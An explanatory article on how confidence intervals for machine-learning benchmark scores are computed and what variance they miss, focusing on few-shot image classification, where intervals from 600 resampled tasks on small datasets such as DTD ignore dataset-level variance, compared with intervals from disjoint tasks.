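# Confidence intervals for machine-learning benchmark comparisons and the variance they capture or miss

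## What does a confidence interval on a benchmark score claim?

A machine-learning benchmark is a set of test problems that researchers use to measure and compare models. Each problem, such as an image to classify or a question to answer, is called an item. The model earns a score on each item, often 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the benchmark score is the average of the item scores. That average would have been somewhat different with another set of items of the same kind or, for many models, on a second attempt at the same items. A confidence interval is a range around the score, such as 76.5% to 83.5%, that expresses how large such chance differences are likely to be.

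Researchers have often reported benchmark scores without confidence intervals. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) described an industry habit of printing the highest score in bold without necessarily testing whether the lead could be due to chance. In *A Review of and Best Practices for Comparing Machine Learning Models*, Williams (2026) reports finding a satisfactory model comparison in only one of five papers he reviewed for a recent leading conference.

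Reading an interval requires four terms. The target, or estimand, is the quantity the analyst wants the interval to contain, such as a model's expected accuracy on all school-level algebra questions. The population of inference is the set of items, tasks, classes or conditions the analyst wants the conclusion to cover. Here it is all school-level algebra questions, most of which nobody has written down. The standard error is the standard deviation of the estimate over imagined repetitions of the evaluation, or roughly how far the score typically lands from its long-run average. Coverage is the share of those repetitions in which the interval contains its target.

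### The usual formula

Let $s_1, \ldots, s_n$ be the scores on $n$ items and $\bar{s}$ their average. Suppose that the items are independent draws from one population, in which scores have mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ (the average squared distance from the mean). Variances of independent quantities add, so the sum of the scores has variance $n\sigma^2$. Dividing the sum by $n$ divides its variance by $n^2$:

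$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar{s}) = \frac{n\sigma^2}{n^2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

The standard error is the square root of this, $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. Nobody knows $\sigma$, so the analyst substitutes $\hat{\sigma}$, the standard deviation of the observed scores. The last ingredient is the central limit theorem: the average of many independent draws with finite variance follows approximately a normal curve, even when the single scores are only zeros and ones. About 95% of a normal curve lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre, which gives the interval

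$$\bar{s} \pm 1.96\,\frac{\hat{\sigma}}{\sqrt{n}}$$

For scores of 0 and 1, the variance is $\bar{s}(1-\bar{s})$. A model that answers 80% of 500 questions correctly therefore has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2 / 500} = 0.0179$, or 1.79 percentage points, and an interval of 80% plus or minus 3.5 points. Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of $n$, halving the interval to about 1.75 points on either side takes four times as many questions, or 2,000.

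The derivation assumed independence when it added the variances, but question scores in real benchmarks are often correlated. MGSM, a test of grade-school mathematics, has 2,500 questions, but they are 250 problems translated into several languages, and a model that fails a problem in French will probably fail it in German too. Miller computed a clustered standard error, which allows for correlation between scores within a group, for Anthropic models on this benchmark and found it 1.88 times as large as the usual standard error. On DROP, where many questions concern the same passage of text, the ratio was 3.05, so the usual formula would give an interval about a third as wide as it should be.

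The items must also be identically distributed, meaning they all come from the same population by the same process, and there must be enough of them for the normal curve to be a fair approximation. With 29 correct answers out of 30, the formula gives an interval from 90.2% to 103.1%. With 30 out of 30, it gives an interval of zero width, even though 30 questions are too few to establish that the true score is 100%. *Spark-LLM-Eval* (2026), a paper on a software framework for evaluating language models, uses the Wilson interval for proportions because it behaves better near 0 and 1. Other corrections exist for averages of only a few units.

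### What the 95% refers to

*What are confidence intervals?*, a handbook page from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives the standard reading. If someone samples the same population many times and computes a 95% interval each time, about 95% of those intervals will contain the true value. The 95% is a property of the procedure. The interval from 76.5% to 83.5% either contains the true value or does not, and the analyst cannot tell which.

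Under the normal approximation, a 95% confidence interval contains the score from a repeat evaluation of the same size about 83% of the time, not 95%. The second score also varies by chance, so the difference between the two scores has a standard error $\sqrt{2}$ times as large as either one's.

A confidence interval depends on a hypothetical repetition of the evaluation, and the analyst has to say what that repetition would consist of. Suppose a model always gives the same answer to the same question and got 400 of 500 right. Repeating the evaluation on the same 500 questions will give 80% every time, so the standard error over such repetitions is zero. With 500 fresh questions from the same source, the score will move by a point or two. The usual formula gives plus or minus 3.5 points in both cases, since its only inputs are the 500 scores. That interval is right for repetitions with fresh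 questions, but far too wide when the same questions are reused.

A confidence interval on a benchmark score can describe a model's accuracy on the benchmark's own problems or its accuracy on the population they represent. NIST's *New Report* (2026) calls these benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. Miller assumes that the questions are a random draw from a "hypothetical, infinite, unseen" population. In *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, Ye (2026) argues that if the analyst cares about the benchmark itself, the spread in difficulty between its problems is not sampling noise. Ye gives the example of a model that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. Its score is one half on every repetition, but an interval built for newly drawn problems still has a substantial width.

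Benchmark developers usually write their questions or collect them from exams and websites, then discard some, rather than drawing them at random from a list of all possible questions. An interval that treats the questions as a random draw measures how much the score would vary across such hypothetical draws. It doesn't account for a systematic difference, such as a benchmark whose questions are all easier than the ones people will put to the model, and adding more questions from the same source will not reveal one.

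### The bootstrap

Some benchmark scores, such as medians, ratios and rankings, have no convenient formula for their standard error. Efron (1979), in *Bootstrap Methods*, introduced a general method for estimating it by repeatedly resampling the data instead of deriving a formula.

1. Start from the $n$ observed item scores.
2. Draw $n$ of them at random with replacement, so that some items come up twice or more and others not at all.
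3. Compute the score on this redrawn set.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, say 10,000.
5. Take the standard deviation of the 10,000 results as the standard error, or take the range between their 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as a 95% interval.

*What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* (Hesterberg, 2014) explains the method as a substitution. Ideally the analyst would draw many new samples from the population, but with only one sample available, the analyst treats it as the population and draws from it instead. For a plain average, the result agrees with the formula. In the example of 500 questions, an unlimited number of rounds again gives a standard error of 1.79 points. This agreement is why Miller regards the bootstrap as unnecessary for simple averages. In small samples, the bootstrap standard error is too small by a factor of $\sqrt{(n-1)/n}$. Hesterberg's data on the minutes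 of advertising in ten half-hours of television gave a bootstrap standard error of 0.416 minutes, compared with 0.441 from the formula.

In step 2 of the bootstrap, the analyst chooses which unit to redraw. That unit varies between repetitions, and everything else stays fixed. Hesterberg's general rule is to redraw in the way the real sample arose. *Sample What You Say* (2026), a paper on whether language models can sample from probability distributions they describe, resamples differently depending on the data. On IFEval, a test of instruction-following, it redraws whole prompts, so that all the instructions in one prompt stay together. Where it pools results from several seeds (the numbers that start a program's random-number generator), it redraws test cases within each seed. Because the seeds never change, the interval leaves out whatever difference a new seed would make.

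*GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, resamples its 225 short scenarios 2,000 times. The paper states that this assumes the scenarios represent a wider domain of relevant scenarios.

Hesterberg advises 1,000 rounds for rough work and 10,000 or more where accuracy matters, because each run of the procedure uses its own random draws and gives a slightly different answer. For the 500 questions, the estimated standard error varies between runs by about 0.04 points with 1,000 rounds and 0.013 with 10,000. Adding rounds reduces this variation but not the standard error itself, which stays at 1.79 points because every round redraws from the same 500 scores.

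### Variance at two levels

Most evaluations involve more than one kind of chance, and the law of total variance separates them. Imagine a school that examines a pupil with one paper, which it picks at random from a large stock. Half the papers are easy and half are hard. The pupil averages 70 marks on any easy paper and 50 on any hard one, and the mark on a given paper varies from sitting to sitting with a standard deviation of 6. Write $Y$ for the mark and $X$ for the paper. The law is

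$$\operatorname{Var}(Y) = \mathbb{E}[\operatorname{Var}(Y \mid X)] + \operatorname{Var}(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X])$$

The total variance is the average variance within a paper plus the variance between the papers' averages. The variance within each paper is $6^2 = 36$. The averages, 70 and 50, each lie 10 marks from the overall mean of 60, so the variance between papers is $10^2 = 100$. The total variance is 136, which gives a standard deviation of 11.7 marks.

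Now suppose that the pupil sits one easy paper 100 times, with no memory of earlier attempts. The 100 marks have a standard deviation of about 6, and the usual formula gives a standard error of 0.6 and an interval of roughly 70 plus or minus 1.2. As an interval for the pupil's expected mark on that paper, it is correct. As an interval for the expected mark over the whole stock, which is 60, it is hopeless: it misses by more than eight marks, and further sittings would only tighten it around the wrong number. Had the pupil taken 100 different papers once each, the standard error would have been $\sqrt{136/100}$, or 1.17, and the interval of plus or minus 2.3 would have had the right coverage for the stock. In general, with $m$ papers and $k$ sittings of each, the variance of the average mark is

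$$\frac{100}{m} + \frac{36}{mk}$$

More sittings shrink only the second term.

In a language-model evaluation the items take the place of papers and repeated answers take the place of sittings. Miller writes the score on item $i$ as an expected score $x_i$ plus a random part with variance $\sigma_i^2$. If the model answers each item $K$ times and the analyst averages the answers, then

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar{s}) = \frac{1}{n}\left(\operatorname{Var}(x) + \frac{\mathbb{E}[\sigma_i^2]}{K}\right)$$

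The part from $\operatorname{Var}(x)$ is data variance, which comes from the choice of questions in the dataset. The other part is run variance, which comes from a model giving different answers to the same question; *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls it prediction variance. Miller's example assumes that the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions, so $\operatorname{Var}(x)$ is 1/12 and the average run variance is 1/6. Using two answers per question instead of one then cuts the variance of the score by a third, and using more answers can cut it by at most two thirds in total.

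With one answer per item, the usual interval includes both parts of the variance but cannot separate them. With several answers per item, the analyst has to average the scores for each item before computing the interval. Treating all $nK$ answers as independent would repeat the mistake of the 100 sittings, and the interval would shrink with every rerun.

### Where the randomness comes from

The two-level picture extends to any number of levels. Experimenters distinguish fixed factors, whose particular values interest them, from random factors, whose values represent a larger set. Williams points out that which factors are random depends on the question. If someone is choosing between two finished models to detect malaria in blood cells, the models are fixed and the test images are random. If they are instead asking which of two training methods works better, the training data are also random,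 because another training set would have produced another pair of models.

The table lists the main sources of randomness in benchmark scores, with the conclusion that makes it necessary to count each one.

| Source | What a repetition would redraw | Counts when the conclusion is about |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | The small classification problems that an evaluator assembles from a dataset | Other tasks from the same dataset |
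| Items | The images or questions in the dataset | New items of the same kind |
| Runs | The model's answers to the same items | The model's expected score, beyond one set of answers |
| Training seeds | The starting weights and the order of the training examples | The training method, beyond one trained model |
| Classes | The categories in the dataset, such as species of bird | Categories outside the dataset |
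| Prompts | The wording and layout of the instructions | Other ways of asking |
| Judges | The people or models that grade the answers | Grades from other judges |
| Datasets | The whole collection, with its origin and manner of selection | Other collections |

A confidence interval can include variance from a source only if that source varied in the evaluation. If a researcher used one prompt, neither the formula nor the bootstrap can estimate how much scores vary between prompts. *GYROval* tests a single wording of each scenario, so it treats variation between prompts as outside its scope.

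Even an interval computed from many units can miss variation in the data if the units all draw on the same material. In few-shot image classification, a model learns new categories from a handful of labelled pictures. Evaluations typically average over hundreds of tasks built from one dataset, and the same pictures appear in many of the tasks. Lafargue, Smith and colleagues (2024) point out in *Oops, I Sampled It Again* that the resulting interval describes what would happen if the evaluation were repeated on "exactly the same data".

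## How is an interval computed from resampled tasks, and what does it miss?

In few-shot image classification, a model adapts to new categories using a few labelled images of each. For example, it might have to tell five mushroom species apart given five photographs of each. The model has normally already learned general visual features from a large collection of other images.

### What a few-shot task contains

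*Matching Networks for One Shot Learning* (Vinyals, Blundell and colleagues, 2016) evaluated models on N-way k-shot tasks, which many papers call episodes. The evaluator picks N classes and gives the model k labelled images of each (the support set). The model then classifies other images of the same classes (the query set), and its accuracy on them is its score for the task. In a 5-way, 5-shot task with 15 queries per class, the model learns from 25 images and classifies another 75, and random guessing would score 20%.

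Few-shot researchers split a dataset by class rather than by image because no test class may appear in training, as *Episode-specific Fine-tuning for Metric-based Few-shot Learners with Optimization-based Training* (2025) explains.

Methods differ in how they learn from the support set. In *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*, Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017) convert each image into a list of numbers, average the lists of the support images in each class, and assign each query image to the class with the nearest average. Other methods fit a standard classifier, such as logistic regression, to those numbers, or adjust the whole network on the support images, which is called fine-tuning.

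The score on a single task depends heavily on which classes and images happen to be drawn. Five breeds of dog are harder to tell apart than a dog, a ship and three kinds of furniture, and in a 1-shot task one blurred photograph can spoil the results for a whole class. *Uniform Sampling over Episode Difficulty* (Arnold, Dhillon and colleagues, 2021) measured the difficulty of 10,000 test tasks from one dataset, defined as the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct query labels, and found that it roughly followed a bell curve. Averaging over many tasks reduces the effect of this variation on the score, and it requires no extra labelling because even a small dataset yields an enormous number of different tasks.

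Shimabucoro, Hospedales and Gouk (2023) argue in *Evaluating the Evaluators* that the average across tasks suits applications with many small problems, such as personalised content tagging, where each user is a separate task and poor results for a few users are tolerable. The average may not be what a user needs in medicine, where one task might be detecting one disease. A low score on that task would mean systematic misdiagnosis, however good the average.

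### The standard procedure

Lafargue and colleagues describe the algorithm that most few-shot papers use. The evaluator fixes the number of tasks $T$ and the numbers of ways, shots and queries, then follows these steps.

1. Draw the classes for one task at random from the dataset's test classes.
2. From each of these classes, draw support images and query images at random, with no image in both sets.
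3. Fit the model to the support set.
4. Classify the query images and record the share of correct answers, $A_t$.
5. Return all the images to the dataset.
6. Repeat steps 1 to 5 until there are $T$ scores.
7. Compute the mean $\bar{A}$ and the standard deviation $s$ of the $T$ scores, and report $\bar{A} \pm 1.96\,s/\sqrt{T}$.

An image can appear only once within a task, but step 5 allows it to appear in any number of tasks. Images are therefore sampled with replacement across tasks, as in the bootstrap.

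Step 7 uses the usual formula with tasks, rather than individual answers, as the observations. *Learning to Focus* (2021) describes an evaluation with 600 tasks, five classes and 15 queries per class as 45,000 classification results. Those results are not independent, because all 75 answers in a task depend on the same support set. Using one score per task accounts for this correlation, as a clustered standard error does, but not for correlation between tasks.

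Bootstrapping the $T$ task scores gives practically the same interval. This method resamples the tasks but keeps the dataset fixed.

### The variance of the average

Whether the tasks are independent depends on whether the dataset counts as fixed or random. Call the dataset $D$, and let $m(D)$ be the expected accuracy on a task drawn from it. An evaluator could find $m(D)$ exactly by running every task that the dataset allows. Once $D$ is fixed, each pass through steps 1 to 5 starts from the same images and makes fresh random choices, so the scores are independent. If one score has variance $v(D)$ around $m(D)$, then

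$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar{A} \mid D) = \frac{v(D)}{T}$$

Now suppose that the people who built the dataset had photographed other examples of the same categories. The value of $m(D)$ would have been somewhat different. Let $\mu$ be its average over all such hypothetical datasets and $d$ its variance, and let $v$ be the average of $v(D)$. The law of total variance then gives

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar{A}) = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{v(D)}{T}\right] + \operatorname{Var}(m(D)) = \frac{v}{T} + d$$

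The first term is task-sampling variance and the second is data variance. More tasks drive $v/T$ towards zero and leave $d$ untouched.

The same result follows from the correlation between tasks. For two different tasks, the corresponding rule for covariances gives

$$\operatorname{Cov}(A_1, A_2) = \mathbb{E}[\operatorname{Cov}(A_1, A_2 \mid D)] + \operatorname{Cov}(m(D), m(D)) = 0 + d$$

If the dataset happens to contain unusually clear photographs, all the tasks built from it tend to be easier. The scores are therefore correlated across hypothetical datasets, with a correlation of $d/(v+d)$. The variance of their average is the sum of $T$ variances of size $v+d$ and $T(T-1)$ covariances of size $d$, divided by $T^2$, which again gives $v/T + d$.

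The standard deviation $s$ cannot capture $d$. It measures how far the task scores lie from their own mean, and a shift shared by every task moves the mean by the same amount, so those distances don't change. Hence $s^2$ estimates $v$, and the reported interval reflects only $v/T$.

Lafargue and colleagues call this a closed confidence interval because it treats the dataset as fixed. It targets $m(D)$, the model's average accuracy on tasks from that dataset. An open confidence interval targets $\mu$ and has to reflect both terms. One way to obtain one is to use each image in at most one task, which leaves far fewer tasks.

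The standard margin of $1.96\,s/\sqrt{T}$ would be valid for the average over an environment if tasks were generated as in the two-level model that Shimabucoro and colleagues describe. In that model, the environment supplies a new data distribution for every task, and the support and query images come from that distribution, so the tasks share no finite pool of images. The standard procedure instead draws all tasks from one finite dataset.

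### Six hundred tasks from 840 images

The Describable Textures Dataset has 5,640 images, 120 in each of 47 categories. It is one of ten datasets in the *Meta-Dataset* collection (Triantafillou, Zhu and colleagues, 2019). The test portion contains 840 images, which corresponds to seven categories. Lafargue and colleagues drew 600 tasks from the test portion, each with 5 classes (ways), and with 5 labelled examples (shots) and 15 test images (queries) per class. Logistic regression on features from CLIP, a network trained on pairs of images and texts, had an accuracy of 79.59% plus or minus 0.52 points.

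Each task uses 100 images, so the 600 tasks make 60,000 draws from 840 images and use each image about 71 times on average. There are 21 ways to choose five categories out of seven, so each combination comes up about 29 times. Two tasks share about 12 images on average. More than $10^{134}$ different tasks are possible, because changing a single image makes a new task, but they all draw on the same 840 texture images.

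The interval implies that a single task's score has a standard deviation of $0.52 \times \sqrt{600}/1.96$, or about 6.5 points. If the model had an 80% chance of answering each of the 75 queries correctly, independently, the standard deviation would be only about 4.6 points. The additional variation comes from differences between tasks in their classes and support images.

With 2,400 tasks instead of 600, the interval would halve to plus or minus 0.26 points. The evaluator would use each image about 286 times but learn nothing more about textures outside the dataset.

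How badly the interval misleads about $\mu$ depends on $d$, which the 600 scores cannot supply. As an illustration, assume that $m(D)$ has a standard deviation of 2 points across hypothetical datasets, so that $d = 4$. The standard error from task sampling is $0.52/1.96 = 0.265$ points. The total standard error is then

$$\sqrt{0.265^2 + 2^2} = 2.02 \text{ points}$$

The reported interval extends only 0.52 points on either side of the score, which is 0.26 times the total standard error. A normal variable falls within that distance of its mean about 20% of the time, so the nominal 95% interval would contain $\mu$ for about one dataset in five. An interval with 95% coverage would extend 4.0 points on either side.

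The next table repeats the calculation for other numbers of tasks, under the same assumption about $d$.

| Tasks | Average uses of each image | Reported 95% interval, in points | Actual coverage of $\mu$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 7 | ± 1.64 | 55% |
| 600 | 71 | ± 0.52 | 20% |
| 2,400 | 286 | ± 0.26 | 10% |
| 60,000 | 7,143 | ± 0.05 | 2% |

Coverage gets worse as $T$ increases. The estimate improves slightly, because $v/T$ falls, but the interval shrinks much faster than the error does.

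A weak correlation between tasks is enough to produce this result. With $v = 42.2$ (the square of 6.5) and $d = 4$, the correlation is 4/46.2, or less than 0.09, but the 600 tasks estimate $\mu$ only as precisely as about 11 independent tasks would. Adding more tasks from the same images could not raise that number above 12.

### What a closed interval is good for

Closed intervals measure simulation error, which is the error from estimating $m(D)$ with a random sample of tasks. The dataset and the model determine $m(D)$ exactly, but the evaluator has to sample because running every task is impossible. Running more tasks can make the interval as narrow as the evaluator wants. With a standard deviation of 6.5 points per task, a margin of half a point takes about 650 tasks, and a margin of a tenth of a point takes about 16,200.

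*Decompose, Compare, and Decide* (2026) tests three multimodal language models, which accept images as well as text, on four image datasets. It plots each model's running average over up to 1,000 tasks, with a band of one standard error on either side. The plots show when the average has settled, so readers can avoid interpreting early fluctuations.

A closed interval is also suitable for checking whether someone has reproduced a published result. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *A Closer Look at Few-shot Classification*, first compared their own versions of several methods with the published scores on the same dataset. Such a check is meant to use the same images, so $d$ plays no part. Suppose two laboratories run the same trained model on DTD with 600 tasks each and report 79.6% and 80.5%. The standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{2} \times 0.265$, or 0.375 points. The gap of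 0.9 points is 2.4 times the standard error, so the laboratories should look for a difference in their code or data processing.

Even for this limited purpose, the interval must be based on the same number of tasks as the average. *Learning to Focus* repeats its 600-task test ten times to reduce the effect of task sampling, then reports the mean accuracy and the mean of the ten intervals. The accuracy is an average over 6,000 tasks, but the interval is as wide as one computed from 600, so as a closed interval it is too wide by a factor of $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2.

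The distinction between closed and open intervals matters less when the dataset is very large. The test portion of Quick Draw, a collection of drawings by players of an online game, has 7.7 million images, so few images will come up twice in 60,000 draws. Lafargue and colleagues note that the assumption of independence may then hold approximately. This applies only to the images, because there are far fewer classes and tasks still share them.

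### How the convention spread

Vinyals and colleagues created miniImageNet, a set of 100 classes with 600 small colour images each that became a standard benchmark, but they reported few-shot accuracies without intervals. A year later, Snell and colleagues gave 95% intervals over 600 miniImageNet test tasks with 15 queries per class. Their 5-shot accuracy was 68.20% plus or minus 0.66 points. Their table also copies intervals for older methods from an earlier paper by Ravi and Larochelle, so the practice of reporting them was slightly older.

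Sampling 600 tasks reuses images much less on miniImageNet than on DTD. The test split that Snell and colleagues used has 20 classes and 12,000 images, so their 5-shot evaluation would have used each image about five times.

Chen and colleagues averaged results over 600 tasks with 16 queries per class and published their code as a common testbed. *Novelty-Prepared Few-Shot Classification* (2020) copied several of their results into its tables and also evaluated its new method on 600 tasks. Reusing published results in this way probably helped keep the 600-task count in use, since old and new results are easier to compare when the procedure is the same.

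Triantafillou and colleagues applied the convention to datasets of very different sizes. They recommended averaging over 600 tasks on each of their ten datasets, whether the test portion had 840 images or several million. They also used the intervals to rank models, treating two as tied on a dataset if a 95% test on the difference between their mean accuracies was inconclusive. For models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the intervals on the textures dataset extended 0.69 to 0.90 points on either side of the mean. One model with 68.04% accuracy tied for first place, while another with 66.56% was in a three-way tie for third to fifth place, which was averaged to a rank of fourth. The test supports that ranking for the dataset's 840 test images, but the evidence that it holds for other photographs of textures is weaker than the test suggests. How much weaker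 depends partly on whether new images would move both models' scores together.

Later papers sampled more tasks. *Meta-free few-shot learning via representation learning with weight averaging* (2022) used five runs of 600 tasks each. *A Closer Look at Few-shot Classification Again* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2023) drew 2,000 tasks per dataset, which makes a closed interval about 1.8 times narrower than 600 would. On DTD, 2,000 tasks of 100 images would use each image 238 times on average.

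Luo and colleagues used these intervals to test whether the ranking of methods for training a network changes with the method used to adapt it to a task. They combined many training methods with many adaptation methods, and allowed one training method to rank below another if, for every adaptation method, its score was lower or the two intervals overlapped. They could order all the training methods by this rule, so they concluded that the choices of training method and adaptation method are very probably unrelated. Wider intervals would make the rule easier to satisfy. The ordering would still hold, but it would contain more ties and be weaker evidence that the rankings stay the same.

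*ALPINE* (2026) still evaluates on 600 tasks for each of five training seeds. *Few-Shot Learning Pipeline for Monkeypox Skin Disease Classification Using CNN Feature Extractors* (2026) uses 100 tasks and takes its multiplier from Student's t-distribution, which raises it from 1.96 to 1.98 to account for the error in estimating $s$ from a small number of scores. The paper says that its reporting format enables "robust comparisons across backbones, datasets, and shot configurations" (a backbone is the network that extracts the visual features). The t-distribution does not account for $d$, so the intervals support such comparisons only for the images used.

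Other recent papers keep one test set and redraw only the support images. *Few-Shot Remote Sensing Image Scene Classification with CLIP and Prompt Learning* (2025) draws three support sets from the training images, scores each resulting model on the full test set, and averages the three results. Using the full test set removes the random choice of query images, but the test images are still a sample. An interval computed from the three results would again leave out the variance from sampling them.

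*Vision-Language Model-Based Phase-OTDR Event Classification* (2026) reports separate intervals for the uncertainty from support sets and from test images. The paper classifies events, such as disturbances along an optical fibre, from images of the sensor signal. It repeats the evaluation with 20 support sets on the same 720 test images. The mean accuracy is 96.81%, with a 95% interval from 96.61% to 97.00% over support sets. Treating the 720 images as independent draws gives a Wilson interval from 95.25% to 97.86%, almost seven times as wide. With 2,000 support sets, the first interval would shrink to about a tenth of its width, but the second would stay the same. The paper adds that images recorded in the same session may be correlated, so even the wider interval may be too narrow.

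## How much wider is the interval when no image is reused?

Lafargue and colleagues ran the same models on the same datasets twice, once with resampled tasks and once with each image in at most one task. They compared the resulting intervals to measure how much variance closed intervals leave out.

### The two procedures

The experiments used nine of the ten datasets in Meta-Dataset, leaving out ImageNet: Omniglot (handwritten characters), Aircraft, CUB (birds), DTD (textures), Fungi, VGG Flower, Traffic Signs, Quickdraw and MSCOCO (everyday objects). The image features came from CLIP or from DINO, which was trained on unlabeled images. Each network was tested with three ways of adapting to a task: logistic regression, fine-tuning, and nearest class centroid, the averaging rule of prototypical networks. Every task had 5 classes, with 5 labeled examples and 15 query images per class.

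Both networks date from 2021, and in the same paper the newer DINOv2 beat them on most of the datasets, so their accuracies are weak evidence about current models. Comparing the intervals is still useful because their widths depend mainly on the number of tasks and on how much scores vary between tasks.

For the closed intervals, the researchers drew 600 tasks by the standard procedure. For the open intervals, they drew tasks that share no images.

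1. List the classes that still have at least 20 unused images, enough for 5 support images and 15 queries.
2. If fewer than five classes are on the list, stop drawing tasks and go to step 5.
3. Otherwise, pick five classes from the list at random, each with the same chance.
4. Draw 5 support images and 15 query images from each, remove them from the dataset, and return to step 1.
5. Score the model on all $T$ tasks and report

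$$\bar{A} \pm t_{T-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{T}}$$

The multiplier $t_{T-1}$, from Student's t-distribution, is 2.45 for seven tasks and approaches 1.96 as the number of tasks $T$ grows. When no image is reused, the size of the dataset largely determines $T$, whereas in the standard procedure the evaluator can choose any number of tasks.

### Widths from 840 images to 7.7 million

The table gives the intervals for logistic regression on CLIP features.

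| Dataset | Test images | Disjoint tasks | Closed interval, in points | Open interval, in points | Open divided by closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DTD | 840 | 7 | ± 0.52 | ± 4.50 | 8.7 |
| VGG Flower | 1,425 | 11 | ± 0.23 | ± 0.84 | 3.7 |
| Aircraft | 1,500 | 14 | ± 0.85 | ± 5.59 | 6.6 |
| CUB | 1,770 | 15 | ± 0.28 | ± 1.88 | 6.7 |
| Omniglot | 13,180 | 131 | ± 0.49 | ± 0.89 | 1.8 |
| Fungi | 13,463 | up to 134 | ± 0.88 | ± 1.89 | 2.1 |
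| Traffic Signs | 39,252 | up to 392 | ± 0.87 | ± 0.92 | 1.1 |
| MSCOCO | 151,545 | up to 1,515 | ± 0.78 | ± 0.63 | 0.8 |
| Quickdraw | 7,710,295 | about 2,000 | ± 0.66 | ± 0.36 | 0.5 |

The paper does not list the numbers of disjoint tasks, but for the four smallest datasets they can be worked out from the accuracies. Each task has 75 queries, so an average over $T$ tasks must be a whole number of correct answers divided by $75T$. On DTD, the four printed open accuracies are 84.00%, 80.76%, 86.10% and 84.19%. These match 441, 424, 452 and 442 correct answers out of 525, which is seven tasks, and no other number of tasks possible with 840 images fits all four. For Omniglot, the count follows from the class sizes. Triantafillou and colleagues give 20 images per character, and a task uses all 20 images of each character it includes, so 659 characters make 131 tasks with four characters left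 over.

On DTD, the closed intervals for logistic regression and fine-tuning on the two networks are all separate, which suggests a clear ranking of the four combinations, but the open intervals all overlap.

Most of the widening comes from the fall in the number of tasks. If task scores had the same standard deviation $s$ under both procedures, the ratio of the widths would be

$$\frac{t_{T-1}}{1.96}\sqrt{\frac{600}{T}}$$

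For the seven tasks on DTD this is 11.6, and the four observed ratios run from 8.7 to 11.3. For Omniglot it is 2.2, and the observed ratios run from 1.8 to 2.1. We shouldn't expect exact agreement on the small datasets. A standard deviation estimated from seven scores is typically off by almost 30%, so the width of the DTD interval is uncertain. Scores near 100% also vary less, which narrows both kinds of interval. On CUB, for example, logistic regression has an open interval of ±1.88 points with CLIP at 97% accuracy and ±4.03 points with DINO at 90%.

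The open interval on DTD is for an average over seven tasks, which is noisier than an average over 600, so it is wider than the 600-task average would need, even allowing for new images. The seven tasks give a rough upper limit on $d$, the variance of the dataset's average $m(D)$. Because DTD has equal class sizes, the expected average over the disjoint tasks, for a given set of images, is $m(D)$. By the law of total variance, the variance of the seven-task average is therefore $d$ plus a part due to which seven tasks the sampler made. Dividing the four open margins by 2.45 gives standard errors between 1.8 and 2.4 points, so the standard deviation of $m(D)$ is probably no more than about 2 points. The earlier illustration assumed 2 points, which gave the closed interval 20% coverage of $\mu$. At 1 point, the coverage would be 38%.

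### Why the order reverses on very large datasets

On MSCOCO and Quickdraw, the closed interval is wider than the open one. On Quickdraw, 600 tasks reuse hardly any images, so the closed interval is close to an open interval for 600 tasks, apart from the effect of classes that tasks share. The disjoint sampler can draw many more than 600 tasks, and that alone makes its interval narrower.

The Quickdraw run must have ended long before the images ran out. Using them all would have produced about 77,000 tasks and an interval of roughly ±0.06 points. The reported interval of ±0.36 points corresponds to about 2,000 tasks, so the researchers probably limited the number of tasks.

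In the table by Lafargue and colleagues, open intervals are on average 4.0 times as wide as closed ones across 36 pairs. Their text evidently swaps the two terms when it describes closed intervals as "on average 3.8 times larger" than open ones. The abstract in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* is consistent with the table, since it describes "a notable underestimation by the predominant method". The figure of 3.8 may also include the nearest-centroid results, which the table leaves out.

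Neither average is a useful correction factor for other papers. The ratio averages 7.4 on the four smallest datasets and 0.7 on the two largest. It also depends on the number of tasks, and 600 is an arbitrary choice. With the 2,000 tasks per dataset that Luo and colleagues used, the average ratio would rise from 4.0 to 7.3.

### The averages move too

On several datasets, average accuracy differs between resampled and disjoint tasks by much more than chance would explain, so the two procedures do not estimate the same quantity. With logistic regression on CLIP features, accuracy on Traffic Signs is 82.99% ± 0.87 points with resampled tasks but 77.02% ± 0.92 with disjoint ones. On MSCOCO, it falls from 72.27% to 67.97%.

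The sampling algorithm suggests an explanation. The standard procedure returns images after each task, so every class always has the same chance of selection. The disjoint sampler also picks evenly, but only among classes that still have enough images. Small classes run out early, so large classes appear in more tasks and count for more in the average. Lafargue and colleagues do not discuss this effect.

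Suppose a dataset has five classes with 200 images each and five with 2,000 each. Each task uses 20 images from each of five classes, so a small class can appear in ten tasks and a large one in 100. The small classes will run out within roughly the first 25 tasks, and the 80 or more tasks that follow will all contain the same five large classes. Under standard sampling, that combination would come up once in 252 tasks on average. If the five large classes are hard to tell apart, the disjoint average will be much lower than the standard one, even though both come from the same images.

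If this explanation is right, the averages should change only where class sizes are unequal and the sampler runs out of images in some classes. The next table shows this test on the five larger datasets, again with logistic regression on CLIP features. The last column divides the change by its standard error, treating the two averages as independent.

| Dataset | Images per class | Does the sampler exhaust classes? | Resampled tasks | Disjoint tasks | Change, in points | Change in standard errors |
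|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omniglot | 20 in every class | Yes | 90.55% | 91.04% | +0.49 | 1.0 |
| Quickdraw | About 150,000 on average | No | 75.79% | 75.54% | −0.25 | 0.7 |
| Fungi | Probably unequal | Yes | 70.86% | 74.78% | +3.92 | 3.7 |
| Traffic Signs | Unequal, about 200 to over 2,000 | Yes | 82.99% | 77.02% | −5.97 | 9.3 |
| MSCOCO | Probably unequal | Yes | 72.27% | 67.97% | −4.30 | 8.4 |

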